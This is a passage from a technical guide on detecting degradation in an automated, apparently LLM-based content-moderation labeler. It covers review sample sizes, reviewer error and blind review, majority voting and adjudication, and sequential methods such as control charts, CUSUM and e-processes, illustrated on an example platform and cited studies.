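The formula assumes that the team draws each post separately. Reviewing a whole discussion thread or everything one account posted is often more convenient, because the reviewer has to understand the context only once. But a labeler that misses one post in a thread is more likely to miss the others, so each extra post adds less information.

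If reviewers see m violating posts from each thread and the correlation between errors in the same thread is ρ, the team has to multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five violating posts per thread and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the team needs 73 violating posts instead of 33. If the labeler always gets either all five right or all five wrong, the correlation is 1, five posts provide only as much information as one, and the team needs 165. Drawing single posts from many threads avoids most of this increase.

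### Checking many subgroups

To detect the 15-point drop separately in each of ten languages, the team needs 33 violating posts from each. At 5% prevalence, finding them takes 6,600 reviews in total.

If each of the ten checks has a 5% false-alarm rate and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. To bring that chance back to about 5%, the team must lower each check's rate to 0.5%. This raises z<sub>α</sub> to 2.58 and the required sample to 58 violating posts per language, or 11,600 reviews in total. That is more than half of the example platform's daily posts, so most teams would have to spread the work over weeks, accept a larger detectable drop, or check fewer languages.

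The problem is worse when a team searches through many possible groups after seeing the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested a search method that compares real groups with artificial "decoy" groups to filter out coincidences. It shuffled the errors at random 50,000 times, so any pattern the method found had to be false. On one benchmark, LongBench v2, the method with 100 decoys reported at least one false pattern in 22.6% of the trials. Requiring the pattern to also appear in a second set of items reduced this to 8.4%. With 1,000 decoys, the two figures were 9.8% and 3.7%. A weak group found this way is a reason to draw a fresh sample from that group before changing the labeler.

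### Common rules of thumb

Many teams choose a sample size without calculating it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that researchers seldom justify the size of their validation samples and that no method for choosing it is widely accepted. The table applies three common rules to the example platform. In each case, the alarm threshold is the lowest that keeps false alarms at or below 5%, and the sample contains the average number of violations.

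| Rule | Reviews | Violating posts | Alarm at | Chance of detecting the 15-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 100 | 5 | 3 misses | 10% |
| 1% of a day's posts | 200 | 10 | 4 misses | 22% |
| 95% confidence, 5% margin of error | 385 | 19 | 5 misses | 53% |
| Formula | 660 | 33 | 7 misses | 75% |
| Formula with NIST's correction | 800 | 40 | 8 misses | 82% |

A fixed percentage, such as 1%, is a poor guide to how many posts people should review. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 of 97,696 election posts, citing earlier simulations in which about 1% was enough when human coders agreed well. A sample of 1,000 was reasonable there because 60% of the posts fell into at least one harmful category. With 2,000 posts a day, however, 1% would be 20 reviews containing one violation, while with 2 million it would be 20,000 reviews,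 30 times as many as the formula requires.

*SEMODS* (2026), a catalogue of AI models for software engineering, used a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error to choose a sample of entries to check by hand. For a large population, this gives 385 items. The 5% margin applies to a share of the whole sample, such as overall agreement. On the example platform, 385 reviews would contain only about 19 violating posts, so the margin for sensitivity would be about 13 points either way. *SEMODS* also had second annotators label 10% of the sample, which on the example platform would be 38 posts, about two of them violating.

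Several papers recommend 100 items or fewer, but mostly for purposes other than detecting degradation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) says that 50 to 100 are usually enough to show that an LLM can replace a human annotator. A successor, *AltRA-Test* (2026), recommends at least 100 after testing LLMs on 20 datasets. LLMs that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100 as well, but the score that determined whether they passed kept changing as the researchers added items. This matters more for monitoring, which depends on changes in the score, than for a one-off decision, which needs only the pass/fail result.

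The size of the drop that 100 reviews can detect also depends on which items are reviewed. Reviewing 100 violating items can reveal a fall in sensitivity from 90% to about 82%, but reviewing 100 random posts from the example platform would usually miss even a 15-point fall.

Thirty to 50 items are too few to detect a change of 0.05 in kappa for yes-or-no labels, although *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) says they can be enough. The paper's default is 100. In a set with equal numbers of both labels, each label that changes from right to wrong lowers kappa by about 2/n, so one such change in 30 items, two in 50 or three in 100 is enough to exceed 0.05. LLM labels can vary that much between two runs of the same model. By the formula for paired comparisons in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), detecting a change of 0.05 would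 take about 490 items, even if only 5% of labels changed between right and wrong.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calculates a minimum of 80 items, using a formula for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. The calculation sets z to 0.95, which appears to be a mistake, because 0.95 is the confidence level and the corresponding z value is 1.645. With 1.645, the same calculation gives about 240 items.

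AI Evals FAQ's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), a guide for developers of LLM products, recommends reviewing "100 fresh examples every two to four weeks." That is enough for discovering new kinds of failure, because a problem that affects 3% of cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100. But it is far too few to detect a moderate drop in sensitivity when violations are rare. The guide also suggests reading 10 to 20 unusual cases a week between the main reviews, but these cannot count towards an error rate because they are not chosen at random.

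## Making the human labels reliable enough to judge by

The review counts in the previous section assume that the human label is always right, but reviewers misread posts and forget parts of the policy. Each of their mistakes either makes a correct automated label look wrong or hides an incorrect one.

### How reviewer mistakes hide a drop

For a yes-or-no label, a reviewer and the labeler disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Let d be the labeler's error rate and e the reviewer's. If their mistakes are independent, only the labeler is wrong on d(1 − e) of posts and only the reviewer on (1 − d)e, so

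observed disagreement = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

When the example labeler's sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%, its error rate, d, rises from 1.45% to 2.20%. With a perfect reviewer, disagreement would rise by the same 0.75 points. With a reviewer who is wrong on 3% of posts, disagreement rises from 4.36% to 5.07%. That increase is almost as large, but the starting level of disagreement is three times as high, and about two-thirds of it comes from the reviewer's mistakes. The extra disagreement adds chance variation, so the sample-size formula gives about 5,460 reviews to detect the fall in agreement, up from 1,820.

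Reviewer mistakes also distort measured sensitivity. The same reviewer would call 570 of the 19,000 permitted posts violating, along with 970 of the 1,000 real violations. Before the drop, the labeler marked about 879 of these 1,540 posts, so its sensitivity appears to be 57%. After the drop, it appears to be 48%. The 15-point drop therefore looks like about 9 points, and detecting it takes about 2,220 reviews, compared with 660 for a perfect reviewer. Because measured sensitivity depends heavily on the reviewers, a team should compare it only with a baseline from equally reliable reviewers.

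If the team knows e, it can calculate the labeler's true error rate as (observed disagreement − e) / (1 − 2e). This correction removes the bias but does not reduce the number of reviews needed, and it is sensitive to mistakes in e. If e is 3% but the team assumes 2%, the healthy labeler's calculated error rate is 2.46%, which is higher than its real error rate after the drop.

Real reviewers can be wrong far more often than 3% of the time. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), paid online workers labeled German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. An expert then relabeled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' labels, and agreed with the workers' majority label on 88.3% of them. If the expert was always right, the majority label was wrong 11.7% of the time, and at that error rate the example platform would need about 21,000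 reviews. But these comments were harder to label than random posts, because the researchers had chosen comments about immigration and added extra hostile ones.

Unscreened workers can be less reliable than the labeler they check. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 online workers repeated labeling tasks from published research and agreed with the original human coders less than LLMs did.

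Better questions can make human labels more reliable. When Hakimi's team asked one overall question in a first pilot, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.18. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure. Some of the improvement may come from screening, since the team kept only six of its eight recruits.

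Agreement also depended on the topic. Pairs of workers agreed on 56–69% of comments in the most contested groups and on over 90% in clear-cut ones. A shift towards contested topics can therefore increase disagreement with the labeler even if the labeler is as good as before.

### Mistakes that people and the labeler share

Reviewers' mistakes make the labeler look worse than it is if they are independent of the labeler's mistakes, but better if the labeler makes the same ones. Suppose a quarter of the example platform's violations are again of the new kind, of which the labeler catches only 30%. If reviewers don't recognise the new kind either, they call all 250 of these posts permitted. They then count only 750 violations, of which the labeler caught 675, so measured sensitivity is still 90% although the true figure is 75%.

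The 75 new violations that the labeler caught now count as false positives, so the measured false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. A team that trusted these figures might change the prompt in a way that made the labeler catch even fewer of the new violations.

More reviews of the same kind cannot fix this. The team needs labels from people who know something the usual reviewers do not, such as policy experts or speakers of the dialect in which a new insult is spreading.

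### One reviewer, three reviewers or an expert

If three reviewers each make independent mistakes at rate e, their majority is wrong at a rate of

3e² − 2e³.

For e = 3%, this is 0.26%. Another option is *adjudication*, in which an expert makes the final decision on items whose labels differ. The table shows what each method needs to detect the fall in agreement on the example platform, assuming that mistakes are independent and the expert is always right.

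| Method | Posts | Reviewer labels | Expert decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5,460 | 5,460 | None |
| Three reviewers on every post | 2,120 | 6,350 | None |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 2,120 | 4,360 | None |
| One reviewer, and an expert if reviewer and labeler disagree | 1,880 | 1,880 | 80–95 |

Reviewing every post three times costs more than reviewing more posts once each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related finding by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions, a large enough budget is better spent on labeling new items than on relabeling old ones. Asking a third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same majority as asking all three every time, but needs only about two-thirds as many labels.

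A majority vote helps less than the formula predicts because reviewers tend to get the same posts wrong. Pinterest compared a majority of three with a single trained, non-expert reviewer on three gold sets. The first two rows come from Dobi and colleagues and the third from Tian and colleagues. All changes are in percentage points.

| Gold set | Sensitivity | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
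| Policy area A | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 |
| Policy area B | +2.8 | −1.3 | +2.7 |
| Adult content | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |

Pinterest does not publish the single reviewer's error rates, but the differences it reports between that reviewer and various LLMs on adult content are consistent with a reviewer who missed about 26% of violations. If three such reviewers made independent mistakes, their majority vote would miss about 17%, a gain of 9 points, but the actual gain was 4 points. A majority vote corrects occasional slips well, but it helps much less with posts that most reviewers find hard.

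Adjudication looks like the best value in the table, but it undercounts errors. When the reviewer and the labeler make the same mistake, they agree, so the post never reaches the expert and counts as correct. The table barely shows this bias because it assumes the two make mistakes independently, in which case the healthy labeler's measured error rate falls only from 1.45% to 1.41%.

When reviewers and the labeler make the same mistakes, the bias can hide the whole drop in sensitivity. Suppose again that reviewers call every post of the new kind permitted. The labeler agrees on 175 of these posts, so nobody checks them further. It disagrees on the other 75, and the expert confirms that these are violations. The team now counts 825 violations, of which the labeler caught 750. Measured sensitivity is 91%, slightly higher than before the new posts appeared, while true sensitivity has fallen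 to 75%.

Medical researchers face this problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that retesting only the patients whose two results differ is usually not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

The remedy is to also send the expert a random sample of agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that the expert cannot tell which is which. In the case above, a random sample of 200 of the day's 19,660 agreements would include about two shared mistakes. Each would count as about 98 mistakes in the estimate, so the estimate would be correct on average but imprecise until the team had combined samples from many days.

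If a team cannot afford expert checks, it should at least describe its figures accurately. For medical tests without a reliable reference, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" to terms like "sensitivity", which imply the truth is known.

### Why reviewers should not see the automated label

Reviewers who see the labeler's answer tend to accept it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this through an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five people labeled each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid vaccination. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

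The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when people worked unaided and 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. People who saw suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with about 54 for unaided workers, but they also had to rate the suggestions.

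The task was subjective, and experts might resist suggestions better than online workers. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with objectively correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions, which they had written themselves but presented as AI output. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as mixed-up digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the instructions to recognise. Everybody saw the suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

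Moderation errors are often of this last kind. If reviewers on the example platform noticed only 31% of the labeler's misses, measured sensitivity would be 97% before the drop and 91% after it. A team that expected 90% would conclude that the degraded labeler was working well.

Beck's team also found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the correct value after each rejection. Blind review avoids this problem because disagreeing with the automated label takes no more effort than agreeing with it. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference.

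The evaluation tool in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) still shows reviewers an LLM judge's labels, but it makes them choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This probably isn't enough to keep their labels independent, because many of Schroeder's workers followed the suggestions even though they also had to choose labels themselves. Reviewers shouldn't see confidence scores either. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a study of image labeling, people corrected fewer of the items marked as low-uncertainty. That saves effort if the scores are accurate, but it means reviewers miss more of the errors that a degraded labeler makes with high confidence.

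In *When Models Disagree*, a much smaller study from May 2026 by Najera, Moon and colleagues, one annotator wrote a short theme for each of 40 public comments on a US food-assistance rule. After seeing the themes that four LLMs had proposed, the annotator changed 21 of the 40 labels (52.5%). Twelve of the changes adopted a theme that an LLM had proposed, and nine introduced a new one.

The figure comes from one annotator and 40 comments, many chosen because the models disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers in general would change their labels. The study did not measure whether the new labels were better, and the annotator might have changed some labels on a second reading even without seeing other labels. In one case, the annotator realized from a quotation picked out by an LLM that the first label had been too narrow. Seeing other labels can therefore be useful, but the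 team should record the blind label first and use only that to calculate error rates. Reviewers can discuss the differences afterwards.

Blind review fails if reviewers get their answers from an LLM. If half the reviews on the example platform came from a model that made the same mistakes as the labeler, measured sensitivity after the drop would be 87% instead of 75%. A different model would not be fully independent of the labeler either. In Schroeder's experiment, Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the unaided human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

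One way to detect whether reviewers are copying a model is to give them some posts that the automated labeler is known, from expert labels, to get wrong. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the labeler much more often than colleagues do on these posts may be copying.

### Rare violations and changing standards

People who search for something rare often miss it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the share of positive items from 10% to 90%. People missed a larger share of the positives when positives were rare, and raised more false alarms when positives were common.

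On the example platform, only 5% of posts in a uniform sample are violating. If reviewers missed 30% of the violations, independently of the labeler, 270 correctly marked posts a day would count as false positives, raising the labeler's measured false positive rate from 1% to 2.4%.

Extra votes do not always help. In one of the study's experiments, people missed more than half of the positives when positives made up 10% of items, and extra votes did not reduce the miss rate. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of violations, their majority vote misses about 65%.

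Sampling risky posts more often makes violations more common in the review queue, but seeing more violations can change reviewers' standards. A team that switches to risk-weighted sampling should therefore measure a new baseline, or it may mistake a change in its reviewers for a change in the labeler.

Reviewers' standards can also shift while the mix stays the same, and even a small shift can cause a false alarm. Suppose the example platform's reviewers used to label every post correctly but have become slightly stricter and now call 1% of permitted posts violating. This adds 190 apparent violations, of which the labeler marked only about two. The labeler's measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 76%, almost the same as in the real drop.

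The software can reveal such a shift by putting old posts back into the queue, unmarked, once reviewers have had time to forget them. The team then compares each new answer with the reviewer's earlier one, and with an expert's label if there is one. The expert labels matter because a reviewer can make the same mistake both times. If the policy has changed since the first review, an expert has to label the post under the new policy.

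The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose reviewers change their answers on 16 of 200 repeated posts. Eight changes in each direction would suggest ordinary inconsistency. But if 13 go from "permitted" to "violating" and three go the other way, the reviewers have probably become stricter, since chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. Borderline posts are the most useful ones to repeat, because a small shift in standards rarely changes the answer on an obvious one.

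Detecting a rise in the reviewers' overall error rate from 3% to 6% takes about 260 hidden posts with expert labels. If one review in ten is a hidden post, that means about 2,600 reviews. Most teams can therefore check their reviewers as a group fairly often, but need longer to check each individual. Assigning posts at random also helps, because differences between reviewers then cannot come from one of them getting harder posts.

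### Labels with no single right answer

People can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is insulting or an answer is helpful, so a dissenting label is not necessarily a mistake, and an expert's decision may be just another opinion. Two statistical tests compare the automated labeler with a typical human reviewer instead of with a single correct answer.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or that person agrees more with the others. Suppose two people call a post insulting, one does not, and the LLM calls it insulting. When the test leaves out the dissenter, the LLM matches both of the others and the dissenter matches neither, so the LLM wins. When it leaves out one of the other two, the LLM and that person each match one of the remaining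 two, so they tie.

Let ρ<sub>f</sub> be the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person left out, and ρ<sub>h</sub> the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. The LLM beats that person if the data show with statistical significance that

ρ<sub>f</sub> > ρ<sub>h</sub> − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. It passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple tests.

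Large teams seldom have the same people label every item. The test's successor, *AltRA-Test*, does not require this. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the LLM's, and compares agreement with and without the replacement. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. If the all-human figure is R, the LLM may lower it by at most

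0.1 × (1 − R).

For example, if alpha among people is 0.43, the lowest acceptable alpha with the LLM is about 0.37. The LLM passes if alpha stays at or above this limit in at least about 95% of the repeated draws.

In simulations with four possible labels, an LLM that was more accurate than the human labelers passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate LLMs passed less than 5% of the time. Yes-or-no labels require more items than labels with several categories. On real data, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with the standard prompt, and the outcome depended strongly on the dataset.

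The successor test is meaningful only if people agree to some extent. In the simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when alpha among people was below 0.1, and the paper recommends a minimum of 0.2. An LLM can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a minority. If the minority's view matters, the team can run the test separately within each group, as long as each item has at least three labels from that group.

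A team that repeats the successor test to check whether the labeler has declined should expect false alarms. In the simulations with 100 items, even an LLM that is better than the people fails 12% of the time, so one failed retest is weak evidence of a decline.

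## Testing week after week without constant false alarms

The review counts so far are for a single check, but a team monitoring a labeler repeats the check every week or even every day. If a healthy labeler fails a weekly test 5% of the time and the weeks are independent, the team can expect two or three false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%.

A stricter test solves this but requires more reviews. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year at 5%, each weekly test may fail a healthy labeler only 0.1% of the time. In the sample-size formula, this raises z<sub>α</sub> from 1.645 to 3.09 and the number of violating posts per check from 33 to 75, or 1,500 reviews a week on the example platform. The test also doesn't use results from earlier weeks.

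### Control charts

Factories also have to test repeatedly without constant false alarms, and Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart for this in the 1920s. A team using the chart plots each period's result and investigates only when a point falls beyond a set line, usually three standard errors from the normal level.

If the example platform reviews 100 random posts a day, it finds about 35 violating posts a week, and the measured sensitivity of a healthy labeler has a standard error of about 5 points. The line is therefore at about 75%, so the alarm goes off at 9 or more misses out of 35. A healthy labeler triggers it in 0.6% of weeks, or about once in three years. After the fall to 75% sensitivity, the alarm goes off in 53% of weeks. If the team lowers the threshold to 8 misses, it gets a false alarm about once a year and detects the drop in 68% of weeks. The average delay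 is then about ten days for a drop that begins at the start of a week.

The choice of period affects both the false alarm rate and the time to detection. With one point per day, each point is based on only about five violating posts. An alarm at 3 misses out of 5 detects the drop in 10 days on average but produces three false alarms a year. An alarm at 4 misses reduces false alarms to one every six years, but detection then takes 64 days.

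The chart judges each point alone, so three bad weeks in a row cause no alarm if all are just above the line. *SPC slides 7*, from a statistics course at the University of the Aegean, recommends such charts for large, abrupt shifts and a running total for small, persistent ones.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The running total is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and the statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. After each review of a truly violating post, the team adds a score that measures how much better the result fits a degraded labeler than a healthy one. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

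- for a miss, ln(25% / 10%) = +0.92
- for a catch, ln(75% / 90%) = −0.18

A miss counts about five times as much as a catch, so the team can simply add 5 points for each miss and subtract 1 for each catch. The total never goes below zero:

S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + score of review n).

Without this floor, a labeler that had worked well for a year would build up a large negative total, and a new drop would have to cancel all of it before the team noticed anything.

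Suppose the alarm line is at 17 points and reviewers check these 13 violating posts:

| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler's result | caught | missed | caught | caught | caught | missed | caught | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 18 |

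The first catch leaves the total at zero. The miss on the second post raises it, but it is almost back to zero by the fifth. Then four misses in eight posts push the total over the threshold. This can happen even if no single day or week looks bad.

### How long detection takes

The delay depends on how much information each violating post gives about the drop. This is the average score per post after the drop:

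I = 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.10) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.90) = 0.092.

If γ is the average number of violating posts that a healthy labeler gets through between false alarms, then

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I,

also counted in violating posts. Lorden (1971) established the theory behind this in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves this delay in the worst case and that, when false alarms are rare, no other method can do substantially better. In 1986, Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, provided that the sizes of both error rates are known.

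At 20 reviews a day, the example platform's reviewers find about one violating post a day. Allowing one false alarm a year means γ = 365, which gives a delay of ln(365) / 0.092, or about 64 posts, which take 64 days to arrive. The table gives the same calculation for larger numbers of daily reviews, and the average delay from an exact calculation with the five-to-one scores.

| Reviews per day | Violating posts per day | Delay by the formula | Exact average delay | Alarm line for the exact figure |
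|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64 days | 27 days | 17 points |
| 100 | 5 | 16 days | 9 days | 25 points |
| 500 | 25 | 4 days | 2.4 days | 34 points |

The formula gives only first-order estimates, which are pessimistic here. They correspond to an alarm line at ln(γ), which for 20 reviews a day is 5.9, or about 32 points. That line guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms, but the true average is more than 20 years. If the team lowers the line until false alarms actually occur about once a year, it detects the drop more than twice as fast.

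The exact figures hold only if the normal sensitivity is known and reviewers make no mistakes, so the first-order figures are safer for planning. Suppose the labeler's normal sensitivity is 88% but the team believes it is 90%. With 100 reviews a day and the line at 25 points, false alarms come almost three times a year instead of once. Reviewer mistakes have a larger effect. A reviewer who is wrong on 3% of posts makes the drop appear to be from 57% to 48%, as calculated earlier. Even with scores adjusted to those figures, the delay the formula gives for 100 reviews a day rises from 16 days to 57.

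Because of the logarithm in the formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 25 violating posts to the delay, which is five days at 100 reviews a day.

A separate CUSUM can follow the false positive rate, using the permitted posts from the same reviews. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 28 days at 100 reviews a day. Each detector produces its own false alarms, so a team that allows one a year for each should expect two a year in total.

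### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A newer family of methods treats monitoring as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the labeler has got worse. Each violating post multiplies the money by 2.5 if the labeler missed it and by 0.83 if it caught it. If the labeler still misses only 10% of violating posts, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 2.5 + 0.90 × 0.83, which is 1 after rounding, so the bet is fair. After the drop, the money typically grows by about 10% per violating post.

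The gambler's money over time is an *e-process*, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed, whatever rule decides when to stop and look. A gambler with fair bets therefore has at most a 1-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. If the team raises an alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the labeler's whole lifetime. The team can look every hour, or more often after a suspicious result, without weakening this guarantee. The guarantee also holds if prevalence changes, as long as the labeler's chance of missing each violating post, given everything seen so far, stays at or below 10%.

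A long healthy period delays detection of a later decline. While the labeler is healthy, the gambler's money typically shrinks by 7% with each violating post. At one such post a day, only a few trillionths of a unit are left after a year. If sensitivity then fell to 75%, the gambler would need more than ten months to reach 20 units.

One remedy is to start a new gambler every day. To keep the lifetime guarantee, their starting stakes must total no more than one unit, so later gamblers get very little. If the nth gambler gets 1 / (n(n + 1)) units, the one who starts after a healthy year needs about 160 days to reach 20 units. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that with this kind of guarantee, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the length of the healthy period.

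Alternatively, every new gambler can get a full unit. The team then gives up the lifetime guarantee, but the average number of violating posts between false alarms is at least as large as the alarm line. With one violating post a day and a target of one false alarm a year, the line is 365 units. Following only the richest gambler is the same as running the CUSUM with its line at ln(365), because the CUSUM scores are the logarithms of the multipliers 2.5 and 0.83. Shin and colleagues recommend adding up all the gamblers' money instead, which reaches the same line at least as early and has the same guarantee.

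Choosing between CUSUM and an e-process therefore mostly means choosing an alarm line. A team with a long, stable record of healthy results can calibrate a lower line for CUSUM and detect drops sooner. A team that has just launched a labeler, or whose normal results fluctuate, is better off with the e-process's guaranteed line.

An average run length can also be misleading. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an extreme example of a monitor that usually raises a false alarm at once but occasionally runs for so long that its average looks excellent. CUSUM doesn't behave like this, but its false alarms come at irregular intervals. If they average one a year, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 63%.

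The ready-made monitoring software in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also offers lifetime guarantees. It checks weekly batches that combine a few human labels with many automated ones. The guarantees are approximate and require enough human labels in each batch. The example platform may not have enough, because its 20 reviews a day yield only about seven violating posts a week.

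### A comparison on real changes to a judge

*Who Drifted* compared three detectors on an LLM judge, using two collections of about 1,500 items each. One contained chatbot answers that people had rated on five qualities, such as correctness, and the other contained summaries rated on four. The study set aside 200 human-rated items from each collection as an anchor set. The current judge rescored a random anchor item after every five items in a simulated stream of 1,200, and the detectors tracked the gap between the judge's score and the human score.

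The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed after item 300 in one of three ways:

- Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The study calls this a version change, although Flash is also a smaller model.
- The same model received a stricter prompt, which lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 for the chatbot answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 for the summaries.
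- The researchers artificially lowered its scores by 0.25.

The rolling z-test compared recent gaps with the normal level after every new anchor score, using a 5% significance level each time. The researchers used 60 unchanged streams to set the alarm threshold for the Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to CUSUM, so that it would raise a false alarm on 10% of them. The e-process also had a 10% limit on false alarms but needed no such calibration. Each result in the table comes from 60 runs, and the figures in brackets are median delays, measured in stream items.

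| Collection and detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | More lenient model detected | Stricter prompt detected | Artificial shift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: rolling z-test | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) | 73% (40) |
| Answers: Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) | 100% (295) |
| Answers: e-process | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) | 97% (120) |
| Summaries: rolling z-test | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) | 83% (50) |
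| Summaries: Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) | 100% (165) |
| Summaries: e-process | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) | 100% (140) |

The z-test was by far the fastest, but its alarms were weak evidence of a change because it also raised them on most streams in which nothing had changed. On the chatbot answers, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the judge changed. The other 44 make up its 73% detection rate, so it missed no change, but a team could not have told them from the false alarms.

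Of the two detectors that kept false alarms under control, the e-process was faster in five of the six cases and much better at detecting the more lenient model. This is probably partly because it adjusts the size of its bets using earlier scores, while a CUSUM-type detector has to be tuned to a particular size of change. Page–Hinkley might have done better on the small shift with other settings.

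Even the e-process was slow to detect the small shift, with a delay of 498 items, or about 100 new anchor scores. The judge was also healthy for only 300 items, or 60 anchor scores, before each change. After a healthy year, the delays could be longer, for the reason described above. For the study's main aim of finding out what had changed, an alarm's reliability still matters more than its speed.

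### Reviewing more when the evidence builds up

A team can vary the number of posts it reviews each day. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposes running a CUSUM on data collected at a constant, modest rate and, when it signals, collecting data as fast as possible until the team either dismisses the suspicion or stops the process.

On the example platform, the team could review 20 posts a day and treat 10 points as a warning. A healthy labeler reaches 10 points about five times a year, and a degraded one takes 14 days on average to reach 10 points. After each warning, the team reviews 1,000 new random posts, which contain about 50 violating ones, and raises an alarm if the labeler missed 10 or more of the violating posts. A healthy labeler fails this second test 2.5% of the time, and a degraded one fails it 84% of the time.

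This plan produces about one false alarm every eight years and detects the drop in 16 or 17 days on average, plus the time the extra reviews take. A constant 20 reviews a day takes 27 days to detect it and produces a false alarm every year. The extra reviews add about 5,000 a year to the regular 7,300. The plan works only if enough reviewers are available at short notice. The second test must also use new posts, because the ones that caused the warning would show more errors than usual even if the labeler hadn't degraded.

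A team cannot react to degradation before its next review, whatever schedule it uses. Cao proves that if past reviews alone decide when to review, the worst-case delay is the time to gather evidence plus the wait for the next label. With 20 reviews spread evenly over the day, that wait is at most 72 minutes, so it matters mainly to teams that review in batches.

Cao also tested monitors that request more reviews when the incoming data change. The experiments used two models trained on Californian census data, one to predict people's incomes and the other their travel times. When a harmful change also altered the inputs, monitors that based reviews on past labels alone took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as those that also responded to the inputs. But inputs often change without making a model less accurate. Data from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from the Californian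 data by similar amounts, yet the income model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The monitor still requested labels for more than 99% of cases in DC.

Missing a real change is a more serious failure for automated labelers, because a new model or prompt doesn't change the posts. Like the fraud monitors described earlier, Cao's input-based monitor often missed changes when only the correct answers changed. In the hardest travel-time test, it raised no alarm in any of 500 runs, while a monitor that relied on past labels missed the change in only two. A team should therefore use changes in content only as an additional reason to review more.

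### Slow decline

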